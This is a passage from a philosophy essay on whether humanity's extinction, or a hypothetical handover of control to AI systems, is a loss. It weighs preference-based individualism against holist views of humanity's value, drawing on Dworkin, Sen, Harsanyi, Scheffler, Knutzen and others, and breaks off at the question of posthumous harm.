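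This relies on an assumption like Bennett's, that we owe nothing to people merely because they could exist. Handfield also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that the argument for delay works the same way if generation 11 would lead wretched lives. He expects this situation to arise eventually, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and conditions elsewhere will worsen in time. The people alive then will have strong reasons of their own to want successors, even though it would be better, all things considered, if those successors never lived.

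### Concern without a project

None of this applies to the nurse, because none of her work depends on humanity's future. A success theorist has to say that the handover does not make her worse off. The nurse could reply that she wants to have belonged to a species that kept control of its future, but Parfit rejects the same argument from the exile who wants to be someone whose children do well.

A success theorist can still agree with Sobel that the nurse's preference deserves some weight in other people's decisions, even though the handover doesn't make her worse off. But if most people who care about humanity's future are like the nurse, an individualist who accepts the own-life restriction can explain only a small part of their concern as concern about their own losses.

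The restriction also draws an awkward line between the nurse and the campaigner. Suppose the nurse starts spending one evening a month addressing envelopes for the treaty. She now has a small stake in its success, so she loses a little if it collapses, although she wanted it to succeed just as strongly before. A success theorist can say that a small involvement brings a small loss, but then the size of the loss depends on how much a person has been able to do. A woman who has been too ill all her life to work for anything could care more than the campaigner and still lose nothing if the treaty collapses.

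## The case for excluding preferences about other people's lives

Under the own-life restriction, the nurse loses nothing by the handover. Other critics can grant that she does lose something and still hold that nobody should give her wish any weight when deciding what to do. They object that the wish is nosy, because it concerns how other people will live, and counting it lets some people's wishes govern other people's lives.

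*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a version of this complaint that people often make about majority rule. Sen imagines a nosy community where most people feel you must sleep on your back, and he thinks society should still leave the choice to you.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) uses an example from Bernard Williams to argue against the view that every preference counts. The majority in some country is so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing the minority is there upsets them. If we add up preferences by strength, removing the minority could count as the best policy. R. M. Hare replied that real people never have prejudices intense enough to outweigh the suffering of the victims. But Chang points out that the prejudice doesn't have to be intense if there are enough prejudiced people and few enough victims. Counting the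 prejudice at a tenth of its strength doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority ten times as large would produce the same result. So these critics want to give such preferences no weight at all.

### Dworkin's argument and Hart's reply

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for excluding preferences about other people's lives in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He defines personal preferences as those for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and external preferences as those about the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favor segregation because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference. He might also favor it because he has contempt for black people, which is an external preference.

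Dworkin thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. He argues that counting external preferences destroys this equality, because my chance of getting what I want then depends partly on "the respect or affection" my neighbors have for me or for my way of life. He calls this a form of double counting.

Dworkin gives the example of a choice between a swimming pool and a theater. Suppose a town can afford only one. Forty residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 will use neither. If all preferences are equally strong and we count only personal ones, the theater wins by 45 to 40. But the other 15 residents admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. If we count their preferences too, the pool wins by 55 to 45. The theatergoers lose because some of their neighbors think more highly of swimmers.

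H. L. A. Hart replied in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979) that excluding external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The town has 100 residents with one preference each, and 55 to 45 counts each of them once. Leaving out the 15 admirers' preferences would deny them equal concern. Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge of double counting begs the question, because the count looks double only to someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

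I think Hart is right about the arithmetic, so Dworkin's case has to rest on what external preferences are about. His later example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. Utilitarians believe everyone's preferences count equally, so they must think the Nazi's political theory is false. Dworkin says they can't consistently help put it into effect.

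Chang doesn't find a strict contradiction here, since a utilitarian can believe a theory is false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But the utilitarian would then be partly a pollster, finding out what people believe about justice and imposing the popular beliefs on those who don't share them. Chang also notes that utilitarians must reject Rawls's theory of justice as well as the Nazi's, so under this argument they would have to ignore the political preferences of Rawls's followers too.

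The nurse's wish for humanity to continue is not much like the Nazi's preference, because it is neither a wish for anyone's preferences to count for less nor a theory of how to weigh them. It doesn't fit Dworkin's definition very well either, because it isn't about giving goods to anyone in particular. Her wish that people rather than AI systems should be in charge is closer to what Dworkin wants to exclude. It is about who holds power, and someone who thinks AI systems could have preferences that matter might call it speciesist.

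### Two readers and one book

Sen's paradox shows that nosy preferences can cause trouble even when nobody is outvoted. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd reader. The prude doesn't want to read it, but he would rather suffer through it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but he would be even more pleased by the thought of the prude's shock. Here is how they rank the three possible outcomes:

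| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| The lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide what he himself reads. We can then compare the outcomes in pairs:

- If the choice is between the lewd reader reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision belongs to the lewd reader. He wants to read it, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it.
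- If the choice is between nobody reading the book and the prude reading it, the decision belongs to the prude. He doesn't want to, so nobody reading it is better than his reading it.
- Both of them would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. So the prude reading it is better than the lewd reader reading it.

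Together, these judgments form a cycle, so whatever society chooses, another outcome is better. The prude reading the book is better than the lewd reader reading it, the lewd reader reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.

The result also depends on a condition Sen calls unrestricted domain, which requires the rules to work for any preferences people might have. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* lists dropping this condition among the standard ways to avoid the result. We could then assume that nobody has preferences like the prude's, but we still wouldn't know what to do when somebody does.

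Sen concludes that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. Others, including Sugden (2008) in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, think he has misdescribed liberty. Robert Nozick, for example, held that people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that society then chooses among the remaining possibilities.

Allan Gibbard would let people waive their rights. The prude could agree to read the book in return for the lewd reader's promise not to, and each would get an outcome he prefers. Sen objected that meddling would then always override personal rights. He also doubted that the lewd reader could make sure the prude read the book. Chang defends Gibbard by arguing that in such a bargain, a person's external preference overrides only his own personal preference, and does so by his own choice.

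I find that persuasive for two adults who can talk to each other, but it doesn't help with preferences about later generations. A man who wants his great-grandchildren to keep his religion can't bargain with them, and they can't turn him down. Nozick's approach applies more easily to these preferences. We could give weight to the man's wish in matters that his descendants' rights leave open, much as legal systems limit how long a dead person's wishes can bind the living.

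### Filtering preferences before counting them

If rights and preferences conflict because some preferences are objectionable, we could filter out those preferences before counting. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that philosophers have been too quick to give up on preferences and turn to rights. He thinks they hesitate to "launder" preferences because they treat preferences as bare rankings and don't ask what underlies them. A sadist and a starving man might gain equally from getting what they want, but Goodin's approach lets us distinguish between their preferences and refuse to count certain kinds.

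Excluding sadistic preferences departs from welfarism as Sen understands it. He compares a policy in which the government takes money from a rich man and gives it to a poor man with one in which it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. If the gains and losses are the same size under both policies, a welfarist has to treat the policies as equally good. Anyone who excludes the sadism has decided that the source of a person's satisfaction matters as well as the amount.

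The economist John Harsanyi believed that a person's own preferences, corrected for mistakes, determine what is good for him. But in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he excludes preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total that society should maximize. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality."

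By 1988, Chang reports, Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion of all external preferences, including kind ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he applies this exclusion to wishes about the distant future, which he calls "extraneous". He isn't sure we need a rule to keep them out of a person's own welfare, since a sensible person will give them very low priority anyway, but he is certain that we should leave them out of the social total, "together with all other external preferences."

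The nurse gives high priority to her wish that humanity continue, so on Harsanyi's account she either isn't sensible or would care less if she were better informed. He doesn't show that either is true. His argument from goodwill doesn't apply to her, since people who wish her well have no reason to object to this wish.

Chang also argues for excluding kind preferences on the ground that they are usually partial. Suppose a white man wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. He isn't malicious and has no political theory, but if we count his sympathies, we let favoritism decide who gets what. An observer who cared equally about everyone would ignore his sympathies. This is a good reason to discount nepotism and tribal loyalty, but it is less clearly a reason to ignore the nurse's preferences, since she doesn't favor any group over another.

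Excluding every external preference also has strange results. Dworkin would leave out even a man's wish to live frugally so that others can have more. Chang replies that a planner following this rule would see no benefit in the hours environmentalists devote to recycling, and would have a reason to get them to stop. Chang therefore counts moral beliefs when they shape what people want for their own lives, but not when they concern how others should live. Under Chang's rule, the campaigner's wish to spend thirty years working for her treaty counts, but her wish that later generations keep to it doesn't.

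Excluding preferences about other people's lives can also mean rejecting a policy that everyone wants. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in 300 years, and everyone now alive would gladly pay a small tax to deflect it. If we count only what they want for themselves, the tax is a cost with no benefit, so we should let the asteroid hit. Counting the interests of people not yet born would avoid this result, but an individualist who counts only people now alive can't do that.

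The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any such filter will sometimes lead to choices that everyone opposes, and they would count all preferences, including objectionable ones. Chang responds by giving unanimous preferences priority and using the filter only when people disagree. This solves the asteroid case as long as everyone wants to pay. But if even one taxpayer didn't care what happens in 300 years, the filter would seem to apply again, and the wishes of billions of other people would be ignored.

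### Counting the same welfare twice

Economists make a different charge of double counting, and Hart's reply doesn't work against it. Suppose a project costs $120 and would give B a benefit worth $100 to her. A is fond of B and values each dollar of benefit to her at 40 cents. A surveyor asks both what the benefit is worth to them. B says $100 and A says $40. The total of $140 is more than the cost, so the project seems worthwhile.

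But no way of sharing the cost makes both of them better off. If B pays the whole $120, she loses $20, which A also counts as a loss. If A pays $40 and B pays $80, B comes out $20 ahead. A values that gain at $8, so he is $32 worse off. In general, B gains only if A pays more than $20, and A then pays more than B's gain is worth to him.

The mistake was to count A's concern for B when B receives the benefit but not when B pays for it. Theodore Bergstrom argued in 1982 that when people care about each other's welfare in this way, we should add up only what the benefit is worth to each person for their own sake. That total is $100 here, so the project fails. Paul Milgrom made a related argument in 1993 against counting sympathy in surveys of what people would pay to protect nature. Chang also cites Ng, who would leave concern for other people's welfare out of social evaluation to avoid "double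 or rather multiple counting."

This argument applies only if A cares about B's welfare as such. Suppose the project instead protects a canyon. B would visit it and values it at $100. A never would, but he would pay $40 for the canyon to exist, whatever B thinks of it. If B pays $90 and A pays $30, each is $10 better off. Leaving out A's $40, which is existence value, would lead us to reject a project that benefits both. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, notes that people can place existence value on a wilderness that perhaps nobody will visit. In that case, there is no visitor whose welfare we could count twice.

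A wish for humanity to survive can be of either kind. Someone might want it only because future people would have good lives, and if we have already counted those lives, her wish adds nothing. We can test this by asking whether she would be just as satisfied if beings with no connection to us led equally good lives instead. The nurse wouldn't be, because she wants *humanity* to continue, so at least part of her wish isn't counted twice. If we count only people alive now, as in the simplest version of the accounting formula, we haven't counted future lives, so none of her wish is counted twice.

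However, the wish that people not marry outside their group also avoids the charge of double counting, because someone who objects to a mixed marriage is usually not concerned with the couple's welfare as the couple sees it. Avoiding this kind of double counting therefore removes some generous preferences but keeps the nosy ones.

### Testing the filters on four wishes

The table shows how four possible filters would treat four wishes about other people or the future.

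| Filter | Humanity survives | My descendants keep my religion | People don't marry outside their group | No AI systems succeed us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude malice | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it only if it comes from ill will | Keeps it, unless it comes from ill will |
| Exclude concern for welfare already counted | Keeps what goes beyond future people's welfare | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps what goes beyond future people's welfare |
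| Exclude what overrides others' choices | Keeps it, unless people choose to have no children | Drops it if they want to leave | Drops it | Keeps it, unless later people choose AI successors |
| Exclude all external preferences | Drops it, on Harsanyi's view | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it, on Harsanyi's view |

The malice filter is too weak. A grandmother from a small religious minority may want young people to marry within it because she fears it will disappear. She may wish nobody harm, and her reason is fairly similar to the nurse's.

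Harsanyi's filter removes her wish, but it removes the nurse's too.

The most promising filter excludes wishes that override other people's choices. It drops the grandmother's wish whenever a couple wants to marry, which is the only time the wish would make a difference. It keeps the wish for humanity to survive if the threat is an asteroid. But if humanity were ending because everyone had decided not to have children, the filter would exclude that wish, since it would be a wish for people to make different decisions about their own families. The filter would count a wish against AI successors if AI systems seized power, but not if a later generation freely chose to hand power to them.

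This filter also needs a list of the choices it protects. Almost any preference about the world conflicts with something that somebody would choose to do. The wish that nobody be murdered conflicts with the choices of murderers, but we don't want to exclude it for that reason. So we have to protect some choices, such as whom to marry, and not others, such as whom to kill. That is a value judgment, even if most people will agree with it.

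A filter could avoid mentioning choices by counting preferences about whether there are any people and excluding preferences about how they live. This would count a racist's wish that some ethnic group die out, so we would have to add that the preference mustn't single out a group. The resulting rule counts the wish for humanity to survive and excludes the wish about marriage, and its wording contains no value judgment. But it also excludes much of what people want for humanity, including the nurse's wish that people go on running their own affairs.

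The grandmother could also ask why we should adopt this rule, which counts the nurse's wish but not hers. The obvious answer is that couples have authority over their own marriages, while nobody has such authority over whether humanity continues. She may not accept that, and the wording of the rule doesn't show that she is wrong. So a filter can separate the two wishes without stating a value judgment, but I don't see how anyone could justify the filter without making one.

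An individualist can make that judgment without becoming a holist, because it concerns people's authority over their own lives rather than the value of humanity. But she has to give up James's presumption in favor of every demand. He would give the grandmother's wish some weight but let the couple's stronger wish prevail. On the individualist's new view, the grandmother's wish would have no weight even if the couple barely cared whether they married.

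## The case that humanity's value comes before anyone's preferences

Filters sort preferences into those that count and those that don't. Holists think we should start with the value of what people care about rather than with their preferences. The retired nurse, for example, wants humanity to continue because she thinks it is worth continuing. If you asked her what extinction would destroy, she would probably mention music, science and children before any wish of her own.

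### What holists value

Frick likens humanity to a great work of art, but he doesn't think we must sustain it in all circumstances. If our descendants' lives would not be worth living, he writes, the reason to ensure humanity's survival "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled." Frick also values more than the biological species. Wallace, who discusses humanity as an object of love, notes that Frick includes our sense of history, our cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children.

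In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler goes further than he did in *Death and the Afterlife*, giving four kinds of reason to care about the people who will come after us. We have an interest in their existence, because much of what we do has value only if others carry it on. We love humanity, and would grieve at its end even if our own projects were safe. We value things like singing, friendship and jokes, which would vanish with humanity. Finally, he thinks something like reciprocity holds between us and future people, because we depend on them for the value of our activities much as they depend on us for their existence.

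All four of Scheffler's reasons start from attachments people already have. Meijers and Wolters (2020), reviewing his book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain that he also recognizes weaker reasons that don't depend on anyone's attachments. If we are right to value humanity, there is some reason to sustain it whether or not a given person cares. Only this part of his view is fully holist.

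Loving humanity is different from caring about the particular people who will make it up. Someone who loves the village she grew up in may want people to be living there in a hundred years without being concerned about any particular one of them. Wallace argues that love of humanity similarly gives us reasons to care that there are future generations, but not reasons to be concerned directly about the fate of individual future people.

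Knutzen thinks that accounts like Scheffler's put too much weight on preservation, since a culture that never changed again could satisfy them. He distinguishes "perpetuation-value", the value of keeping something going, from "progress-value", the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Art can go on indefinitely, but nobody could complete it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation starts where the last one stopped. Knutzen compares scientists to runners in a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they die before the race ends. Extinction any time soon would end science while much of nature was still not understood.

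Knutzen distinguishes the meaningfulness of humanity's future from people's welfare. He thinks discovering a unified theory of physics would make that future more meaningful even if it made nobody better off. He also asks us to choose between a long history with little cultural achievement and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. If average welfare is the same in both, the long history contains more total welfare, but he thinks the shorter one could still be worth choosing.

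Knutzen counts as a holist because he values something about civilization that isn't made up of anyone's welfare. But he denies that humanity is a bearer of value separate from individual people. A runner can want her team to win without believing the team is anything more than its members. So a holist doesn't have to accept the idea of humanity as a corporate entity, which Finneron-Burns finds in much writing about humanity.

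Frick need not regard the handover as a loss, since traditions and families could survive under AI direction. AI systems might finish physics, which would satisfy Knutzen if he cares only that somebody understands nature, but not if he cares that human beings do. Scheffler wants the chain of human generations to continue. Crocker (2021) doubts that our concern depends so much on familiar causal ties to those who come after us, so on his view successors related to us in stranger ways might be enough. A holist who regrets the handover for its own sake has to add that running its own affairs is part of what makes humanity valuable.

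### The presupposition dilemma

Most people who want humanity to flourish also believe that its flourishing would be good. Holists can use this belief to put the individualist in a dilemma, since the nurse is either right or wrong about humanity's value.

- Suppose she is right. Then humanity's value explains why its end would be a loss, and it would have been a loss if she had never been born. Her frustrated preference adds little.
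- Suppose she is wrong. Then her preference rests on a mistake, and she would presumably give it up if someone explained the mistake to her. It is hard to see why frustrating it should count as a loss.

In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves poses a similar choice. Scheffler writes that we have an interest in future generations' survival partly because they matter to us, and Greaves asks how seriously to take the words "to us". If Scheffler means that we value future generations, he has described our psychology, and someone who wondered why she should worry about them can now wonder why she should love humanity. If he means that future generations matter and we recognize it, he has added nothing to the usual moral case for protecting them.

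Scheffler could avoid the choice by appealing only to self-interest, but he rejects that reading, and Greaves thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque". Her fairly conservative estimate is that ten thousand trillion people may live in the future if we avoid premature extinction. Compared with their welfare, the satisfaction living people take in their own activities seems a poor reason to prevent extinction.

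Greaves, however, thinks that when we care about humanity's future, we are recognizing the welfare of the people in it, so she is not a holist. The nurse could therefore be right that humanity's future is valuable but wrong about why. If the dilemma succeeds, it counts against explaining the loss by preferences, but it supports the welfare aggregation view and holism equally.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a related criticism of economists. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to backpack there and many would have enjoyed the resort, but almost all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff concludes that what they wanted as consumers differed from what they judged, as citizens, that the country should do.

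An economist could ask these students what they would pay to keep the valley wild and compare the total with what skiers would pay for the resort. Sagoff thinks this is a category mistake because it treats a judgment about what is right as a want. A judgment can be true or false, and people defend it with reasons. We don't decide whether a defendant is guilty by asking jurors how much they would pay for an acquittal. If Sagoff is right, it is the same mistake to count the nurse's view of humanity in the accounting formula as a preference of a certain strength.

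But people often want what they judge to be right. A student who thinks the resort is wrong may also badly want it stopped, and may give up her weekends to campaign against it. Sagoff shows that we can't test her judgment by measuring how much she wants it to prevail, but not that she would lose nothing if the resort were built.

### Attachments, mistakes and what the individualist can say

One reply to the dilemma is that some preferences don't rest on judgments of value. A mother wants her sick son to recover, but not because she has compared him with other boys and found him more valuable. In "Rescuing Conservatism", G. A. Cohen describes a worn old eraser that he had kept throughout his career. He knew it was unremarkable, but he would have hated to lose it, even if he could have had an identical one in its place. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*,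 similarly argues that we care about humanity's fate because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it.

Part of the nurse's concern may be mere attachment to humanity. She would not accept unrelated beings with equally good lives in humanity's place, but neither would a holist, just as an art lover would not accept a perfect copy in place of a Vermeer. Her refusal therefore doesn't prove that she is merely attached. A better test is whether she would want humanity to continue just as much if someone convinced her that it has no value beyond the welfare of its members. If she would, her preference did not depend on judging that humanity has such value.

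Attachments can also be misplaced. A man who has loved his country's founding hero since childhood may learn that the hero ran a death camp and decide that he should never have loved him. Meijers and Wolters raise this problem for Scheffler. They suspect that love of humanity underlies his other reasons, and if it does, we need to know whether humanity deserves that love. The question hardly arises about love for a mother, but it seems fair to ask it about love for a whole species, given its wars and slaughterhouses.

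The individualist can also reply that a frustrated preference is a loss to the person who has it, whatever the reason for it. The father whose daughter falls ill wanted her to be happy because her happiness matters, but it would be odd to say that he therefore loses nothing. The nurse can likewise lose something even if humanity is valuable in its own right.

This shows that the nurse's loss could be real, but not that it is the main one. When a fire destroys a Rembrandt, we may feel sorry for the people who loved it. But if half as many people had loved it, the loss would not seem only half as bad. An individualist also can't say that the nurse loses something in addition to humanity's own value, because individualism denies that humanity has any such value. If she is a holist, he has to say she is mistaken. His case then depends on whether a preference based on a mistake still counts.

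Suppose a collector owns a forged painting that she believes is a Vermeer. It burns while she is abroad, and she dies without learning about the forgery or the fire. The fire seems to harm her very little if she would have thrown the painting out on discovering the forgery, but more if she would have kept it because she had come to love it. A false belief therefore weakens the claim when the person would have given up the preference on learning the truth, and the dilemma simply assumes that the nurse would have given up hers.

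Mistakes about value also differ from mistakes about facts. An expert can show the collector that the pigment is modern, but nobody can show the nurse that humanity lacks final value without persuading her of a disputed philosophical theory. If preferences stopped counting whenever they conflicted with the true theory of value, we might have to disregard far more than the nurse's. The man whose friends mock him wants real friends because he thinks they are better than convincing imitations. If hedonism is true, he is wrong about that. Yet few people who think he has lost something would want their judgment to depend on refuting hedonism.

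The individualist can therefore keep counting the nurse's preference, but the loss he describes then depends, awkwardly, partly on people not believing his theory. Suppose everyone accepted individualism, and those who had wanted humanity to continue because of its final value stopped wanting that. On the preference view, extinction would then be a smaller loss than it is now, even though the only change in humanity would be its members' opinion of it.

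### A generation that no longer cares

Imagine that in the year 2300, people have lost all interest in humanity's future. They are healthy, cheerful and well informed, and nobody has pressured or deceived them. They see no point in a next generation, and they all agree not to have children. The last of them dies peacefully in 2400.

On the inclusive preference view, these people lose nothing, because none of them has a frustrated preference. If some of them would prefer that humanity end, its ending is a small gain under the formula. An individualist could point to people who died earlier and wanted humanity to go on, like the nurse, but this works only if the dead can lose something. He can't appeal to the unborn if he thinks, as Bennett does, that we owe nothing to people who will never exist.

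Frick's view implies that humanity's end is as great a loss when the people of 2300 don't care about it as it would be if they all did. They are like the owners of a masterpiece who can't see its value and leave it out in the rain.

Scheffler has less to say to people who no longer have the attachments that most of his reasons depend on. In *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, Rulli agrees with him that many of our activities presuppose humanity's survival and that we are already committed to it. Neither point applies to people who have given up such activities and feel no such commitment. For them, Scheffler has only the reasons that don't depend on attachment, which he considers weaker.

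The implications of Knutzen's account are less clear. He suggests that a collective project may be meaningful only if enough of the participants, though not necessarily all, find it meaningful. He also discusses a chain of lights, passed from person to person across the Earth, that would form a beautiful pattern if seen from space. He agrees that the exercise is pointless if nobody will ever see the pattern and the participants get nothing out of it. He thinks science is different, partly because people can identify with it and find meaning in taking part. By 2300 nobody identifies with science or finds meaning in taking part, so it has begun to look more like the chain of lights.

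*Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny 2025) offers a way to avoid this result. It starts from Susan Wolf's account, on which a person's life has meaning when she cares about a worthwhile project and works on it. The life of someone who cares about nothing lacks meaning in this sense, but she still has a reason to regret her situation and to change it. Her parents also had a reason to introduce her to things she might come to love.

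Masny argues that if meaning works the same way for humanity, a species that had never taken up any valuable project would have a reason to start one, and so a reason to survive long enough to do it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a species that has lost interest. On this account, the indifference of the people of 2300 is regrettable and doesn't show that they have nothing to lose. Their reason to survive disappears only if we can't expect anyone to take up such projects again.

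Masny also denies that humanity could ever finish its business. Knutzen accepts that if science were complete and no other worthwhile goals remained, his argument would give us no reason to regret extinction. Masny replies that artistic creation can't be finished the way a building like the Sagrada Família can, and that laws against slavery need people to keep upholding them. If Masny is right, the people of 2300 can't defend their decision by saying the work is done.

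Many people will feel that something is lost in 2400. An individualist can answer that we are not indifferent ourselves. Someone today who dislikes this ending may be expressing her own preference about the twenty-fourth century, which the inclusive view already counts as hers. This is a good reply, because we cannot consult a judge who has no preference about the case.

The reply is harder to accept if we add one dissenter. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl desperately wants humanity to continue, while everyone else is still indifferent. According to the preference view, the loss among the living has grown from nothing to the frustration of her wish. But she would complain that everyone is throwing away something enormous. Either she is right and the preference view leaves out most of the loss, or the only loss is her frustrated wish and she has misunderstood her own distress.

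The preference view also has trouble when many people care about something worthless. Suppose a craze leaves eight billion people strongly wishing, for its own sake, that a certain boulder on Mars never moves. A meteorite moves it, and nobody finds out. This is a huge loss on the preference view, but it is hard to believe that anything terrible has happened. The individualist could discount the wish because boulders are not worth caring about, but he would then be relying on a judgment of worth that doesn't come from anyone's preferences, as the holist thinks he should.

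Holists also have a difficulty with the people of 2300. If humanity's value gives these people a reason to continue humanity, it gives them a reason to bear and raise children they don't want, for the sake of something none of them cares about. A holist can say that people's authority over their own families defeats this reason, so ending humanity would be regrettable but not wrong. That is consistent, but it means that holism might not change what the people of 2300 should do.

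### How much value is there to lose?

Fanciullo objects that holists can't say how much humanity's additional value is worth compared with the welfare of future people. He begins with a choice between extinction and an endless future in which everyone is miserable. He thinks extinction is clearly better, and that sensible holists will agree. He then imagines futures in which the lives are less and less bad, to find the point at which a holist would want humanity to continue.

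Fanciullo imagines indefinitely many future people, but the argument is easier to follow with a million. Suppose a life barely worth living adds 1 to total welfare, a life barely not worth living subtracts 1, and extinction counts as zero.

| Outcome | Lives at +1 | Lives at −1 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's life is barely worth living | 1,000,000 | 0 | +1,000,000 |
| Half and half | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
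| One more life turns bad | 499,999 | 500,001 | −2 |
| Everyone's life is barely not worth living | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If W is total welfare and V is the additional value of humanity continuing, continuing is better than extinction whenever W + V is greater than zero. Fanciullo expects holists to agree that the outcome in the last row is worse than extinction, so V must be less than 1,000,000.

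He then asks about the outcome with a total of −2. If a holist says it is no better than extinction, V can be at most 2, the difference between a barely good life and a barely bad one for one person. That is very little for something Frick compares to the wonders of nature. If she says it is better, V is greater than 2, and she has to say how much greater. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to set V at 10,000 rather than 400,000.

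She might refuse to give a number. Some philosophers say that Einstein was neither a greater nor a lesser genius than Bach, nor exactly his equal. Perhaps a slightly bad human future compares with extinction in the same imprecise way. But if the outcome in the last row is definitely worse than extinction, "imprecisely equal" must turn into "worse" at some point in between, and she has no principled way to locate that point either.

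Frick's remark that bad lives might "cancel" the reason to preserve humanity suggests another answer. Humanity might have a large additional value, say 300,000, but only while total welfare is not negative. Fanciullo replies that this value would then decide between continuing and extinction only when total welfare was exactly zero, and concludes that it is tiny. This doesn't follow, because when lives are good on balance, an additional 300,000 can greatly increase what we should be willing to give up to reduce the risk of extinction, even though the future would be better than extinction without it.

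The problem with this answer is that a slight change can make the future's value drop sharply. The future is worth 300,000 in the half-and-half outcome, but it would be worth −2 if one person's life were slightly worse. A holist could let the additional value decrease gradually as lives get worse, but she would then have to say how quickly, and Fanciullo could ask his question again.

He admits he hasn't proved such views false. Humanity's additional value might have a definite size that we don't know. Most people who care about more than one thing face the same uncertainty, since nobody can say exactly how much pain a given amount of knowledge is worth. Individualists who count the nurse's preference also have to weigh it against the misery of later people, if they count those people at all. The welfare aggregation view avoids this problem only by counting a single thing.

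A holist who values humanity's control of its own affairs has to say how much happiness that control is worth, but neither Frick nor Knutzen gives her a way to work it out. This gap would matter most if handing control to AI made people better off, for example if everyone born afterwards had a slightly happier life than they would under human direction.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about psychology, and evidence could help. Researchers could find out whether people who no longer believe that humanity is valuable in itself still want it to continue. If they don't, the dilemma correctly explains why people have these preferences. If they do, attachment explains more of the concern than holists allow. Knutzen also thinks it would be worth finding out how widespread concern about the meaning of humanity's future is.

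Such evidence wouldn't show whether the judgments are true. That depends on whether anything is lost when humanity ends in 2400 and nobody minds. If something is lost, preferences can't fully explain why extinction matters, however many people have them. Otherwise, humanity's value depends on somebody caring about it, and a holist would have to accept a weaker position, like the part of Scheffler's view that starts from our attachments.

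An individualist who says that nothing is lost can't argue that a loss must affect someone's experience, because he has already claimed that the betrayed man loses something he never feels. He needs a different reason to think that a loss can go unnoticed but must be one that somebody would have minded. James offered one when he argued that nothing is good or bad in a universe without minds. But the universe of 2300 contains plenty of minds, so his argument doesn't settle whether all of them could be wrong about what is worth keeping, which is what the holist and the individualist disagree about.

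## Whether events after death can satisfy or frustrate the dead

In the handover case, everyone now alive has died by the time AI systems take charge. If nothing that happens after a person's death can be bad for her, the handover is not a loss for any of these people, even if they wanted humans to stay in charge. An individualist who says that humanity's end in 2400 is a loss for the retired nurse has the same problem, since she will be dead by then. Common sense may not support his view. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) says his impression is that most people, if asked, would deny that anything can benefit or harm the dead.

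Suppose the wheat breeder started work in 1980 and died in 2020, still wanting her wheat to feed people. In 2021, a fire destroyed the only seed. If the fire was bad for her, when was it bad for her?

### The Epicurean challenge

Epicurus wrote that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* extends his reasoning to everything that happens afterwards. Applied to the fire, the argument goes like this:

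1. An event can harm a person only if it affects her, and it can affect her only by having some causal effect on her.
2. Nothing can have a causal effect on a person while she doesn't exist, and the breeder stopped existing in 2020.
3. Nothing can have a causal effect before it happens, so the fire had none on her before 2021.
4. Therefore, the fire never harmed her.

The betrayed man's friends mocked him when he was out of the room, and this had no effect on him. Anyone who thinks he was worse off for it has a reason to reject step 1. Another version of the challenge, which Heathwood calls the problem of the missing subject, doesn't rely on step 1. It assumes only that nothing can be bad in itself for a person at a time when she doesn't exist. This assumption applies to the breeder, who didn't exist when her seed burned, but not to the betrayed man, who existed when his friends mocked him.

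This principle allows the cause of a harm to come before its victim exists. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child will be born two years later, it may well harm the child, but the illness, which is the bad thing itself, happens while the child exists. Saying that the breeder still existed in 2021 as a corpse doesn't help either. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) points out that a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no level of welfare, not even zero.

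### Pitcher and Feinberg: she was badly off all along

The standard answer comes from George Pitcher's article "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984). Hauskeller (2017) explains that for Pitcher, the victim is the "ante-mortem person", the woman who was once alive, and not the "post-mortem person". Pitcher agreed that the dead as they are now are hard to regard as victims, and called them "so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*).

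Joel Feinberg eventually reached the same view. In the 1970s he held instead that a person's interests outlive her and are themselves the true subjects of harm. He gave this up in 1984 because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right."

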